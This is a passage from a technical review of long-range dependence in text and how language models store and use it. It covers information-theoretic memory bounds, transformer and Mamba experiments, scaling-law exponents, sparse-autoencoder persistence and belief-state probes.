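The information shared by the two halves of a square magnet of n spins also grows roughly in proportion to the √n spins along the cut, which corresponds to β = 0.5. But nearly all of this information is local detail, and it disappears when a wide enough gap separates the regions.

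The halves of a text meet at a single point, so local detail can account for only a small part of what they share. In the example with numbered facts, removing the middle third of the text would not reduce the information the outer thirds share. Chen and colleagues measured only adjacent passages. Repeating their experiment with a gap that grows in proportion to the passages would show whether English behaves more like the magnet or more like the list of facts. It would also test Wentworth's claim more directly, because that claim concerns things that are far apart.

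How much a small summary loses depends on how we measure the loss. Suppose a reader of the million-statement text remembers only the 100 most common facts from the first half. This keeps 100 of the roughly 570 shared bits, so most of the shared information is lost. But only 0.6 per cent of the statements in the second half concern any other fact, so the 100 bits are nearly as good as the whole first half for predicting a typical statement. This would still be true if the text were a thousand times longer.

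## How much memory a language model needs

If the two halves of a text share more information as the text gets longer, a program that writes such texts needs more memory for longer ones. Chen and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on a language model's memory. Researchers have separately studied how much training text a model needs before it can use distant context.

### The history state

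A language model's history state is everything it stores about the text so far and uses to predict what follows. Chen and colleagues define it as the smallest set of stored quantities that, together with the current token, determines the model's probabilities for every possible continuation.

Suppose a model writes a text. Let X be the first half, x its last token, Z the history state just before that token, and Y the second half. X can affect Y only through Z and x, so these two screen off one half from the other. The data-processing inequality then says that X gives no more information about Y than Z and x do together. That information, in turn, can't exceed the entropy of Z and x:

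I(X; Y) ≤ I(Z, x; Y) ≤ H(Z) + H(x).

If Z consists of d numbers stored in b bits each, and the vocabulary has M tokens, it follows that

I(X; Y) ≤ b d + log₂ M.

With 50,000 tokens, the last term is only 15.6 bits, so almost all the capacity has to come from the history state.

To imitate English at length L, the model must produce texts whose halves share as much information as those of real texts. If this shared information grows as L^β, where β is the Hilberg exponent, then d must grow at least as fast as L^β. This step requires b to stay fixed, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole book. Chen and colleagues also give two proofs for continuous states. One assumes that a small change in the state only slightly changes the model's uncertainty about what follows, so the extra digits are of little use.

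A model may need more memory than the bound indicates, because a summary can take more bits than the information it preserves, as it did in the text made of numbered facts.

### Memory that grows and memory that doesn't

Most language models are transformers, which look back at earlier tokens through an operation called attention. In each layer, the program computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

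y = Σ e^(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(q·kⱼ).

Old keys and values never change, so the program stores them, and Chen and colleagues identify this store with the history state. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, with 768 numbers in each key and each value, so every token adds 18,432 numbers. The store grows in proportion to L, which is faster than L^β for any β below 1. A transformer therefore meets the condition at every length without needing more parameters. However, each new token requires a pass through the whole store, so the total computation grows as L².

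A transformer stores keys and values for each token in the text. It could recompute them all from the text, which takes about 16 bits per token to store, so keeping them amounts to keeping the whole text rather than a summary. Transformers can therefore work well whether or not a compact summary exists.

Recurrent networks and state-space models, such as Mamba, keep a state h of fixed size and update it at each token:

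hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ).

Linear attention also keeps a state of fixed size. It drops the exponential from the attention formula, so the program can add each key and value to one running table and then discard them. A state of B bits has at most 2^B settings, so each of these models is a finite hidden Markov model. If Hilberg's conjecture holds at all lengths, long enough texts will exceed its capacity. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models must be larger for longer texts, which offsets their advantage in speed.

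This may happen only in very long texts. The smallest Mamba model in their experiments, with 130 million parameters, has a state of about 590,000 numbers. Their fits for real text imply that the two parts of a 4,096-token passage share roughly 2,000 bits. Even at one bit per number, the state could hold almost 300 times as much. If their fastest-growing fit continued to hold, the shared information would reach 590,000 bits only at about three million tokens. The bound rules out a fixed state for texts of unlimited length, but it doesn't imply that this model's state is too small for 4,096 tokens.

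### Experiments with GPT-2 and Mamba

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found problems at that length. They first trained GPT-2, Mamba and Mamba2 models of several sizes on the first of their two families of Gaussian sequences. In this family, the information shared by the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of its length. To bring the amount of shared information closer to that of English, they placed 64 independent sequences side by side and treated the 64 numbers at each position as one token. The resulting sequences had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and no model was trained on the same sequence twice.

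The exact probabilities are known for these sequences, so the researchers could measure how far each model's predictions fell short of ideal. GPT-2's shortfall stayed about the same at all three lengths and at early and late positions. At length 256, the Mamba models did about as well as GPT-2, and their size made little difference. As the sequences got longer, the smaller Mamba and Mamba2 models fell behind, and only much larger ones came close to GPT-2 at 4,096 tokens.

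The second experiment used books published before 1919, cut into passages of 4,096 tokens. The ideal predictions are unknown here, so Chen and colleagues compared code lengths. These are the averages over all positions, converted to bits:

| Model | Parameters | Code length (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 4.29 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 4.49 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 4.00 |
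| Mamba | 370 million | 4.15 |
| Mamba | 790 million | 3.99 |

The results by position are more informative about memory than these averages. The smallest GPT-2 and the smallest Mamba performed about equally well near the start of a passage, but GPT-2 did better later on. The two medium-sized models showed the same pattern. The largest Mamba started with an advantage over GPT-2 Medium, which has less than half as many parameters, but lost it by the end of the passage.

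Too little memory would produce this pattern, but so would poor use of the memory available. The states had spare capacity by the count above, so poor use seems more likely at these lengths. The comparison between Mamba models can't separate the two explanations, because a larger model has both a larger state and more parameters for managing it. Enlarging only the state would be a cleaner test.

Chen and colleagues stress that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a model can have enough memory and still predict badly. They also warn against concluding that Mamba is the worse design, since a large Mamba can take less computation to run on long texts than a small transformer.

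### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine the two kinds of memory. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model intended for contexts of a million tokens, and lists Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 as similar designs. Most layers in these models use linear attention, which has a fixed-size state, while the rest use ordinary attention, which keeps exact access to earlier tokens. If one layer in four used ordinary attention, the memory for earlier tokens would grow a quarter as fast as a full transformer's. It would still grow in proportion to the text, so a hybrid meets Chen and colleagues' condition.

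A larger memory doesn't always help, as an example in the same report shows. A program needs only one bit to track whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far, and it flips that bit at every 1. Standard linear-attention layers can't track this at any size. The eigenvalues of the matrix that updates their state lie between 0 and 1, so stored information can persist or fade but never change sign. The report adds that in practice, mistakes written into the state also persist and compound.

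The role of growing memory is easiest to see in tasks that require exact recall. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, studies a test in which a model reads keys paired with random values, scattered among filler, and must then give the value for one of the keys. With V possible values, n pairs contain n log₂ V bits, so a fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of them. Zhou proves that no model can combine fixed work per token, fixed memory, and accurate recall of a number of pairs proportional to the length of the text. None of the 52 designs Zhou classifies has all three properties, and hybrids trade one against another.

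The memory this test requires grows in proportion to length, which is faster than the L^β growth that English requires. Zhou's definition doesn't cover cases where n exceeds the size of the vocabulary, because each key is a single token and no key appears twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, all the values together take about 780,000 bits, which a state as large as the smallest Mamba's could hold at 1.3 bits per number. All five designs Zhou tested recalled fewer pairs than the theoretical limit allows, and the experiments with books also reached a practical limit before the theoretical one.

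Failures on real text are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the relevant knowledge. *L-CUBE*, a 2026 benchmark, avoids this problem by testing models on Gaussian sequences in which researchers can set how fast the block mutual information grows.

### How far back a training set lets a model look

Even a model with unlimited memory has to learn from a finite amount of text which distant tokens matter. Cagnetta and colleagues use this fact to predict how quickly a model improves with more training data.

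They start from the correlations between tokens n places apart, the strongest of which weaken with distance as n^(−a). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of order 1/√P. A real correlation stands out only if it is larger than this:

n^(−a) > 1/√P, or equivalently n < P^(1/(2a)).

The right side of the second inequality sets a horizon, n*, beyond which even the strongest correlations can't be detected in the training text. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model can't use tokens beyond the horizon.

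The next step is to work out what a longer horizon is worth. Let Hₙ be the uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens, and let h be the value it approaches as n grows. If Hₙ − h falls as n^(−g), a predictor limited to the horizon has an excess uncertainty proportional to

(n*)^(−g) = P^(−g/(2a)).

A real model also has some excess loss because it uses the tokens within the horizon imperfectly. If this second loss shrinks at least as fast as the first, the model's total excess loss falls as P^(−g/(2a)). The exponent has no adjustable constants, because a and g can both be measured from text.

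In this formula, the decay of pair correlations determines how much data a longer horizon requires, and g determines how much the longer horizon improves prediction. Under Hilberg's relaxed conjecture, g equals 1 − β, so g depends on the information that whole blocks share.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured *a* directly from token counts and estimated *g* from the losses of well-trained transformers at short context lengths. They then trained models from scratch on datasets of many sizes and measured how fast the loss fell. The ranges in the last two rows are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

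| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent a | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent g/(2a) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 12 points (TinyStories) or all 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should extend the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and cut the excess loss by about a third.

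The theory also predicts that the nth token of context starts to help only once the amount of data, P, reaches about n^(2a). If we divide P by n^(2a) and multiply the loss at context length n by n^g, the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide, and for most of the models they did. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best at a ≈ 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With a = 0.65, the formula would predict an exponent of 0.25 for the overall loss, but the observed loss was compatible with the original prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

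The agreement in the table is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but it covers a narrow range. Even with the largest training sets, the horizon is only a few tens of tokens, and the central value of g for WikiText comes from just three context lengths. The researchers also fitted straight lines to the total loss on logarithmic axes without subtracting a floor. This affects the predicted and measured slopes in the same way, so comparing them is still a fair test of the horizon idea. But the slopes may differ from the exponents that would hold for much larger datasets.

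The exponent also depends on the network that learns the text. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on text from the Random Hierarchy Model, the family of random grammars described earlier. Convolutional networks, which apply the same local operation at every position, improved faster with more data than transformers did. Their structure matches that of the grammar, which gives them access to stronger correlations than those between single tokens. A learner that can detect patterns among groups of tokens can improve before it has enough data to detect the correlations between pairs of tokens.

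### Short ranges before long ones

A growing horizon implies that a model learns short-range dependence first. Scheibner and colleagues saw this order in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained. They measured its code length on web pages at roughly equal intervals during training. The code length was soon close to its final value with short contexts, but it fell much more slowly with long ones and was still falling late in training. They describe the effect as small but significant.

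The order fits the theory, because the model had seen more text at each successive measurement. But Scheibner and colleagues did not compare the length of usable context with the amount of data, so the result does not test the formula. Slow optimisation could produce the same order even if the training text already contained enough evidence of the distant correlations.

### Do scaling laws need power laws in the text?

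A model's loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that these laws can appear even when the training data contain no power laws, so they aren't enough to show that language has them.

The training sequences were random walks on a network of 8,192 points with about 50,000 random links, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point. Such a walk is a Markov chain whose correlations decay exponentially, and neither the frequencies of the points nor those of the steps follow a power law. When small transformers were trained to predict the next point, their loss still approached its floor as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. Power-law fits had about 1/24 the average squared error of exponential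 fits.

A scaling law therefore doesn't show that the data have long-range dependence. In the random walk, the current point is a complete summary of the past. The loss falls gradually because the model has to estimate many transition probabilities. Counting transitions would also give a power law, with an exponent of 1.

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained models on data that was progressively closer to real language. They started with sequences in which each token depended only on the one before, with probabilities taken from English, then used text generated by very small transformers, and finally real web pages. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5 throughout. The exponent for the number of parameters fell from about 1 to about 0.5, so extra parameters helped less as the text became more complex.

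Barkeshli and colleagues' exponent of 0.5 for real text is about three times the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues measured. Two differences probably account for much of the gap. Barkeshli and colleagues subtract a fitted floor, and they show that ignoring it can nearly halve an exponent. Their models also saw at most 100 tokens of context. Once the horizon exceeds the available context, more data can only improve the use of nearby tokens, as in the random walk. The random-walk results therefore don't rule out that a growing horizon controls learning when contexts are long.

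In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives a scaling law without assuming anything about how pair correlations decay. A trained model's information about the language all comes from its t tokens of training text, so it can't predict new text better than an ideal predictor with access to that entire text. If Hilberg's conjecture holds for each additional stretch of text, the ideal predictor's excess uncertainty falls no faster than t^(−(1−β)), and so the model's excess loss can't fall faster either.

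The text made of numbered facts, with β = 0.5, reaches this limit. After 10,000 statements, about 0.7 per cent of new statements concern a fact that has not come up before, and each of these adds one bit to the reader's loss. After a million statements, the share is 0.07 per cent. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the excess loss tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

A similar argument bounds how much a model can gain from more parameters, with the weights in place of the history state and the training text in place of the first half of the passage. Weights that hold n bits can store no more knowledge than can be learned from about n^(1/β) tokens of text, so the excess loss falls no faster than n^(−(1−β)/β).

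With β = 0.8, the limits on the two exponents are 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski cites measured values of 0.095 and 0.076 from an influential early study of scaling laws, and notes that estimates vary widely between experiments. The limits apply to the excess over h. Barkeshli and colleagues report exponents of about 0.5, but these describe the approach to a higher floor, set by short contexts and fixed model sizes, so they don't directly contradict the theorem.

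If the same β applies within documents and across the training text, Cagnetta and colleagues' formula stays within Dębowski's limit only when a is at least ½. Below that value, the horizon P^(1/(2a)) would eventually exceed the length of the training text itself. In both of their datasets, a is close to 0.9. But in the C4 web pages, the mutual information between characters falls as d^(−0.12), so a is about 0.06, and the formula would imply that ten times as much data extends the horizon about 200-million-fold. When pair correlations decay this slowly, detecting them can't be the limit on learning.

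## What language models carry across long contexts

A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so it could use distant text without summarising it. Researchers investigate whether trained models form summaries anyway by examining activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

### Measuring what persists

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measure how similar a layer's activations are at two positions in a text. They first shift and rescale the activations at each position so that their mean is zero and their average squared length is one. If φ_T is the activation at a reference position T near the end of the text, the layer's autocorrelation at lag τ is

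c(τ) = average of φ_T · φ_(T−τ) over many texts.

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The autocorrelation is 1 at lag zero and 0 if the activations at the two positions are unrelated.

If each activation only recorded which token was present, c(τ) would measure how much more often than chance the two tokens match. In deeper layers, an activation can also encode something more general, such as whether the passage is dialogue. This raises c(τ) if the model encodes it in the same direction at both positions.

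Untrained networks also have high autocorrelation at long lags, so a high value alone doesn't show that a model has formed a summary. Before training, attention averages over the whole context almost evenly, so the activations at any two positions combine many of the same inputs. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's small transformer, this produced an autocorrelation that was the same at every lag and grew from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Training replaced it with a different pattern.

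### Symbols that replace their descendants

The small transformer had five layers and learned to predict text generated by the Random Hierarchy Model from a grammar with 32 symbols and eight rules per symbol. Each text had 32 tokens, generated by a binary tree five levels deep. After training, the model's predictions were nearly optimal. Cagnetta and Acevedo knew every hidden symbol in every tree, so they could use regression to measure how much of each activation's variance each symbol explained.

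In the first layer, the activation at the second token of a pair almost entirely encodes the pair's parent instead of the token itself. In the second layer, the activation at the fourth token encodes the symbol above all four. The third layer also keeps such symbols for some time after their last token, as these shares of its variance show:

| Position | Symbol above tokens 1–4 | Symbol above tokens 1–8 |
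|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 0% |
| 5 | 70% | 0% |
| 6 | 36% | 1% |
| 7 | 16% | under 1% |
| 8 | under 1% | 83% |
| 9 | 0% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 42% |

The symbol above tokens 1–4 fades over the next three positions and disappears at position 8, when the symbol above all eight tokens replaces it. This replacement keeps the summary compact, as the tree allows.

The autocorrelation measured from position 31 has a matching staircase shape. It falls after lags of one, three and seven tokens, where the earlier position comes before the end of a pair, a group of four or a group of eight. In the fourth layer, Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute 55 to 95 per cent of the autocorrelation to persistent codes, depending on the lag. This range appears to include symbols whose text was not yet complete. The three completed symbols alone account for 32 to 52 per cent at lags of one to three tokens, and 74 to 83 per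 cent at lags of four to seven. Most of the rest comes from combinations of symbols that the regression can't separate.

The staircase also grew outward one step at a time during training, as the model learned higher levels of the grammar. Other grammars may not produce this order. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers on four-token texts. The models learned the grammar's two levels separately, with a long plateau in between, when each symbol had many usable rules, but learned both at once when each symbol had only a few.

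The model spreads its summary across positions. After 31 tokens, a complete summary needs a symbol for the first 16, but Cagnetta and Acevedo could not detect that symbol at position 31 in the third or fourth layer. The model still uses the first half of the text. They calculate that an ideal predictor would have 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the last token without the first half and 0.23 bits with it, and the trained model reaches 0.23. Attention must collect the information from earlier positions, because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. The fourth layer encodes the missing symbol at positions 16 and 17, and the fifth could retrieve it from there.

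All these results come from one grammar and one training run.

### The same measurement on real models

Nobody knows the hidden variables behind ordinary English, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders to find substitutes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate each of the language model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. People can often say what a feature responds to, such as legal language or the name of a city. Cagnetta and Acevedo define a feature's persistence as the number of consecutive tokens on which it is active.

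In a study of Gemma 2 9B and four other models on Wikipedia articles and The Pile, a varied collection of English text, deeper layers generally had higher autocorrelation and more persistent features. Across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, total autocorrelation on The Pile had a correlation of 0.93 with median persistence but only 0.60 with mean persistence. Because both quantities generally rise with depth, they would be correlated even if neither caused the other, so even the higher figure is weak evidence of a causal link.

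A shuffling test gives better evidence that persistence reflects the order of the text. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run length rises from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When the researchers shuffled the positions in each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the increase is not just due to deeper features being active more often.

However, these runs are short. Some features stay active for tens of tokens, but in every layer fewer than 1 per cent of the features studied have average runs longer than 25. The texts used to measure persistence were only 150 to 225 tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about dependence over thousands of tokens.

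The autocorrelation in the deepest layers also stays above zero across the whole text. This plateau disappeared when Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's average activation, so they attributed it to that average. The average is an offset shared by all positions in a text, and it adds a constant to the autocorrelation, just as differences between web pages can add a constant to correlations between characters. The offset could represent a compact summary, such as the text's subject, but it doesn't explain a power law.

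Sparse-autoencoder features are also imperfect proxies for latent variables. The autoencoders miss up to 30 per cent of the squared length of the activations, depending on the model and layer. A feature can turn off for a single token and then turn back on, which splits one long run into two. The dictionary's size affects which features appear, and nothing guarantees that any of them correspond to the variables that generated the text.

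The researchers also removed a persistent feature from every token in its run except the last, and measured how much the autocorrelation with that last token fell. It fell by about 3 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and by 3 to 13 per cent in the other models. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist had almost no effect. The definition of autocorrelation nearly guarantees this difference, since a direction present at both positions adds to the dot product. The persistent features also made up more of the activation. In Gemma 2 9B on Wikipedia text, removing one took out about four times as much of the activation's squared length as removing a comparison feature. The test confirms that persistent features contribute to the autocorrelation, but it did not measure whether the model's predictions depend on them.

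### Beliefs about hidden states

Stronger evidence that language models use summaries comes from text generated by hidden Markov models. The best possible forecast of such text requires only the probability of each hidden state given the past text. Researchers call this set of probabilities the belief state. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to one, so two numbers specify the belief state however long the past text is.

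*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes an influential experiment in which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from a process with three hidden states. The transformers never saw the hidden states, but a linear probe (a simple regression on the activations) could recover approximately correct belief states from the final layer. A successful probe isn't conclusive, because probes can recover some information about earlier tokens even from a randomly initialised layer, as Cagnetta and Acevedo point out.

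Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the finding to six ordinary language models that had not been trained for the task. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model and probed its activations over the last 5,000. Across 40 such processes, the best probes typically explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the true belief states. When the researchers shuffled the belief states, the probes explained almost none of the variance.

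They also replaced the part of the activation that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the replacement encoded an appropriate belief state, but became much worse when it encoded an unrelated one. Unlike the test with persistent features, this one measured the effect on predictions, so it is good evidence that the models use these summaries.

Qwen3.5-9B's typical prediction was about as accurate as one based on only the last three to five letters, although its activations seemed to contain more information than its output used. The model needed the long context mainly to learn how the process worked, and its accuracy levelled off after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. These results don't show that the summaries reach far back.

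Natural text presumably has many hidden variables at once. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, reports that Shai and colleagues have since found that transformers trained on several hidden Markov models at once form a separate belief about each. Separate beliefs need far fewer numbers than a joint belief, which needs a probability for every combination of states. For 100 independent two-state processes that each produce their own letters, separate beliefs need 100 numbers and a joint belief needs 2^100. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds separate beliefs even when two processes influence each other, with probes that explain more than 99 per cent of the variance.

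Jerpelea also tested a more realistic kind of text. A small language model wrote ordinary prose while a program pushed its activations towards one of eight unrelated features, arranged in a ring. The program stayed on each feature for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a second model on the resulting text and probed it for beliefs about which feature was active.

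The probe explained 49 per cent of the variance in the ideal beliefs and identified the active feature 58 per cent of the time. An ideal observer who knew the whole process would have been right 76 per cent of the time, and random guessing 12.5 per cent. But most of this success doesn't require knowledge of how the features change. A comparison model trained on text in which the program could jump to any of the other seven features scored 41 and 52 per cent on the same two measures. The two models performed equally well before the first switch in each text, when knowing the ring doesn't help, so Jerpelea attributes the later difference to knowledge of the ring. Such beliefs form in natural-looking text, but the evidence is much less clear than with artificial symbols.

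### Do different learners find the same summaries?

If abstractions are a property of the world, different learners should tend to find the same ones. The platonic representation hypothesis in machine learning similarly proposes that models trained on very different data converge on a shared representation of reality. In multilingual models, for example, the activations for a sentence and its translation are most alike in the middle layers.

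Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, derive this pattern from the main assumption that languages share the upper levels of a grammar but differ in the lower levels. They generate a sentence and its translation from the same upper tree, then expand the symbols at the bottom of that tree separately in each language.

The best way to predict the next token is to work up the tree from the tokens, inferring higher and higher symbols, and then work down to the next token. If successive layers of a network carry out successive steps of this calculation, the first and last layers handle symbols specific to one language, and the middle layers handle symbols common to both. The theory also predicts that the more levels two languages share, the more alike they will be in the middle layers. Transformers trained on these artificial languages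 matched both predictions.

Earlier evidence supports the assumption that transformers approximate this calculation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers on a grammar without its upper correlations, then tested them on the full grammar. The transformers were exactly as accurate as belief propagation that incorrectly assumed those correlations were absent.

Doshi and colleagues also trained two models separately, one on each language, and the similarity still appeared. The models were similar in which sentences they placed close together, not in their actual activation values. Within a single model, a probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the model's training data included sentences that mixed the two. When mixed sentences were ten times rarer, the model needed about ten times as much data.

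In this theory, the shared symbols are an exact natural latent for a sentence and its translation. The two sentences are independent given the symbols where their trees separate, and either sentence alone determines those symbols because each string has only one possible parent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that any other latent variable that makes the two sentences independent must also determine these symbols. The theory therefore supports the expectation that different learners find the same summaries, provided that the data contain shared upper levels and both learners have enough data to discover them. When trained on too little data, Doshi and colleagues' models did not learn the shared levels and showed little similarity.

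The theory assumes that shared variables exist, so it can't explain why the world would have them. It makes a further prediction, which the researchers confirmed in the language models Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Each layer carries forward language-specific details from the layer before, so subtracting whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should make the model's representations of translations more similar. This happened in most layers for English paired with Romanian and with Polish. These comparisons are within a single model, so they are only indirect evidence that separate learners develop similar representations. The broader evidence also depends on how similarity is measured. Doshi and colleagues cite a finding that comparisons of which examples lie near each other support the platonic hypothesis, while comparisons of whole representations give it only limited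 support.

Learners can also agree on a summary that isn't compact. One of the artificial grammars has sentences of 16 tokens, 16 symbols at each level and four rules per symbol. If only the lowest level differs between languages, the shared symbols contain 18 of a sentence's 34 bits. Adding a level at the top doubles the sentence's length, and the shared symbols then contain 34 of 66 bits. Two learners could agree on all of these symbols, and the natural latent would still grow in proportion to the text's length.

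### Choosing a level of description

The small transformer's activations encoded pairs of tokens, groups of four and groups of eight at different layers and positions. A researcher who examined only the first layer would conclude that the model recognises nothing larger than pairs, and one who examined only position 31 would miss the symbol for the first half of the text. If natural language has relevant variables at every scale, explaining a model trained on it requires more than one level of description.

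*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing methods from the renormalization group. Current interpretability tools already depend somewhat on scale. In a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary, one feature may respond to scientists in general, while a larger dictionary has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want tools that make the scale explicit, rank features by their importance at that scale, and limit the error from ignoring the less important ones.

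They call the property they need separation of scales. It holds if, with the coarse description fixed, changes to the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a known amount. If the behaviour were a model's tendency to deceive its users, for example, this limit would show that the discarded details could not cause much deception.

In the critical magnet, scaling dimensions show which details can be discarded. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right scale for a neural network, and that even the coarsest description might need very many features.

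A worst-case guarantee also requires more than a summary that preserves nearly all the mutual information. Mutual information is an average, so such a summary can still omit a detail that matters enormously in rare cases, as with the checkerboards of block spins in the magnet. These exceptions may matter most to someone trying to rule out rare but dangerous behaviour in an AI system.

The proposal remains largely untested. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model for studying separation of scales and a general tool for real networks, but leave both to future work. Their plan includes artificial data with a known hierarchy, which would let researchers check a tool's results. They also list ways a tool could fail, such as using the wrong scale or discarding a feature that seems to fade but still affects large-scale behaviour. Cagnetta and Acevedo's experiment is a small step towards such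 a test, because they could compare the activations with the true symbols at every level. However, it provides no guarantee about the effect of what a summary leaves out.

### Summaries or stored detail

Long-range dependence could also come from stored details that a model looks up later. Suppose the surname "Abernathy" appears on the first page of a report, and the model splits it into the tokens "Aber" and "nathy". When "Aber" appears again thousands of tokens later, an attention layer can find the position just after the first "Aber" and retrieve "nathy" as the next token. The activations at the positions in between don't need to contain the name.

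Retrieval of this kind would barely show up in the autocorrelation, which detects information only while it persists in the activations. The experiments with artificial text can't show whether models retrieve text this way either, because once a model has inferred the hidden states or symbols behind such text, it gains nothing by looking up exact phrases.

Attention can also retrieve summaries. The small transformer probably did this when it used the first half of the text to predict the last token. The model may therefore summarise a passage once, store the summary there, and retrieve it later.

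For very long texts, retrieval is probably unavoidable. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activation at one position in one layer consists of 4,096 numbers. Chen and colleagues' fits imply that the two parts of a 4,096-token passage share roughly 2,000 bits, which that activation could hold at one bit per number. If the fits still applied at a million tokens, the two parts would share at least 50,000 bits, far more than the activation could hold. The rest would have to stay in the stored keys and values, either as summaries of many passages or as the original details.

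Experiments with real text give some support to both readings. The near-certain predictions that Scheibner and colleagues found with long contexts could come from exact names and phrases. But in Lufkin and colleagues' test, shuffling the earlier text in chunks of 240 tokens made it less useful, even though most names and short phrases stayed whole within the chunks and attention could still find them. Unless the models are bad at handling shuffled text, they must also use the way a text develops.

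A more direct test would change the details of the distant text while keeping its general content. Researchers could rename every person and place in the first part of a novel, leave the last thousand tokens unchanged, and measure how much the first part still helps the model predict what comes next. If most of the benefit disappeared, it must have depended on the exact names. If most of it remained, they could also paraphrase the first part to check whether the model relied on exact phrases instead. They could also remove persistent features from the distant text and measure the effect on the model's predictions, which Cagnetta and Acevedo's test did not do.
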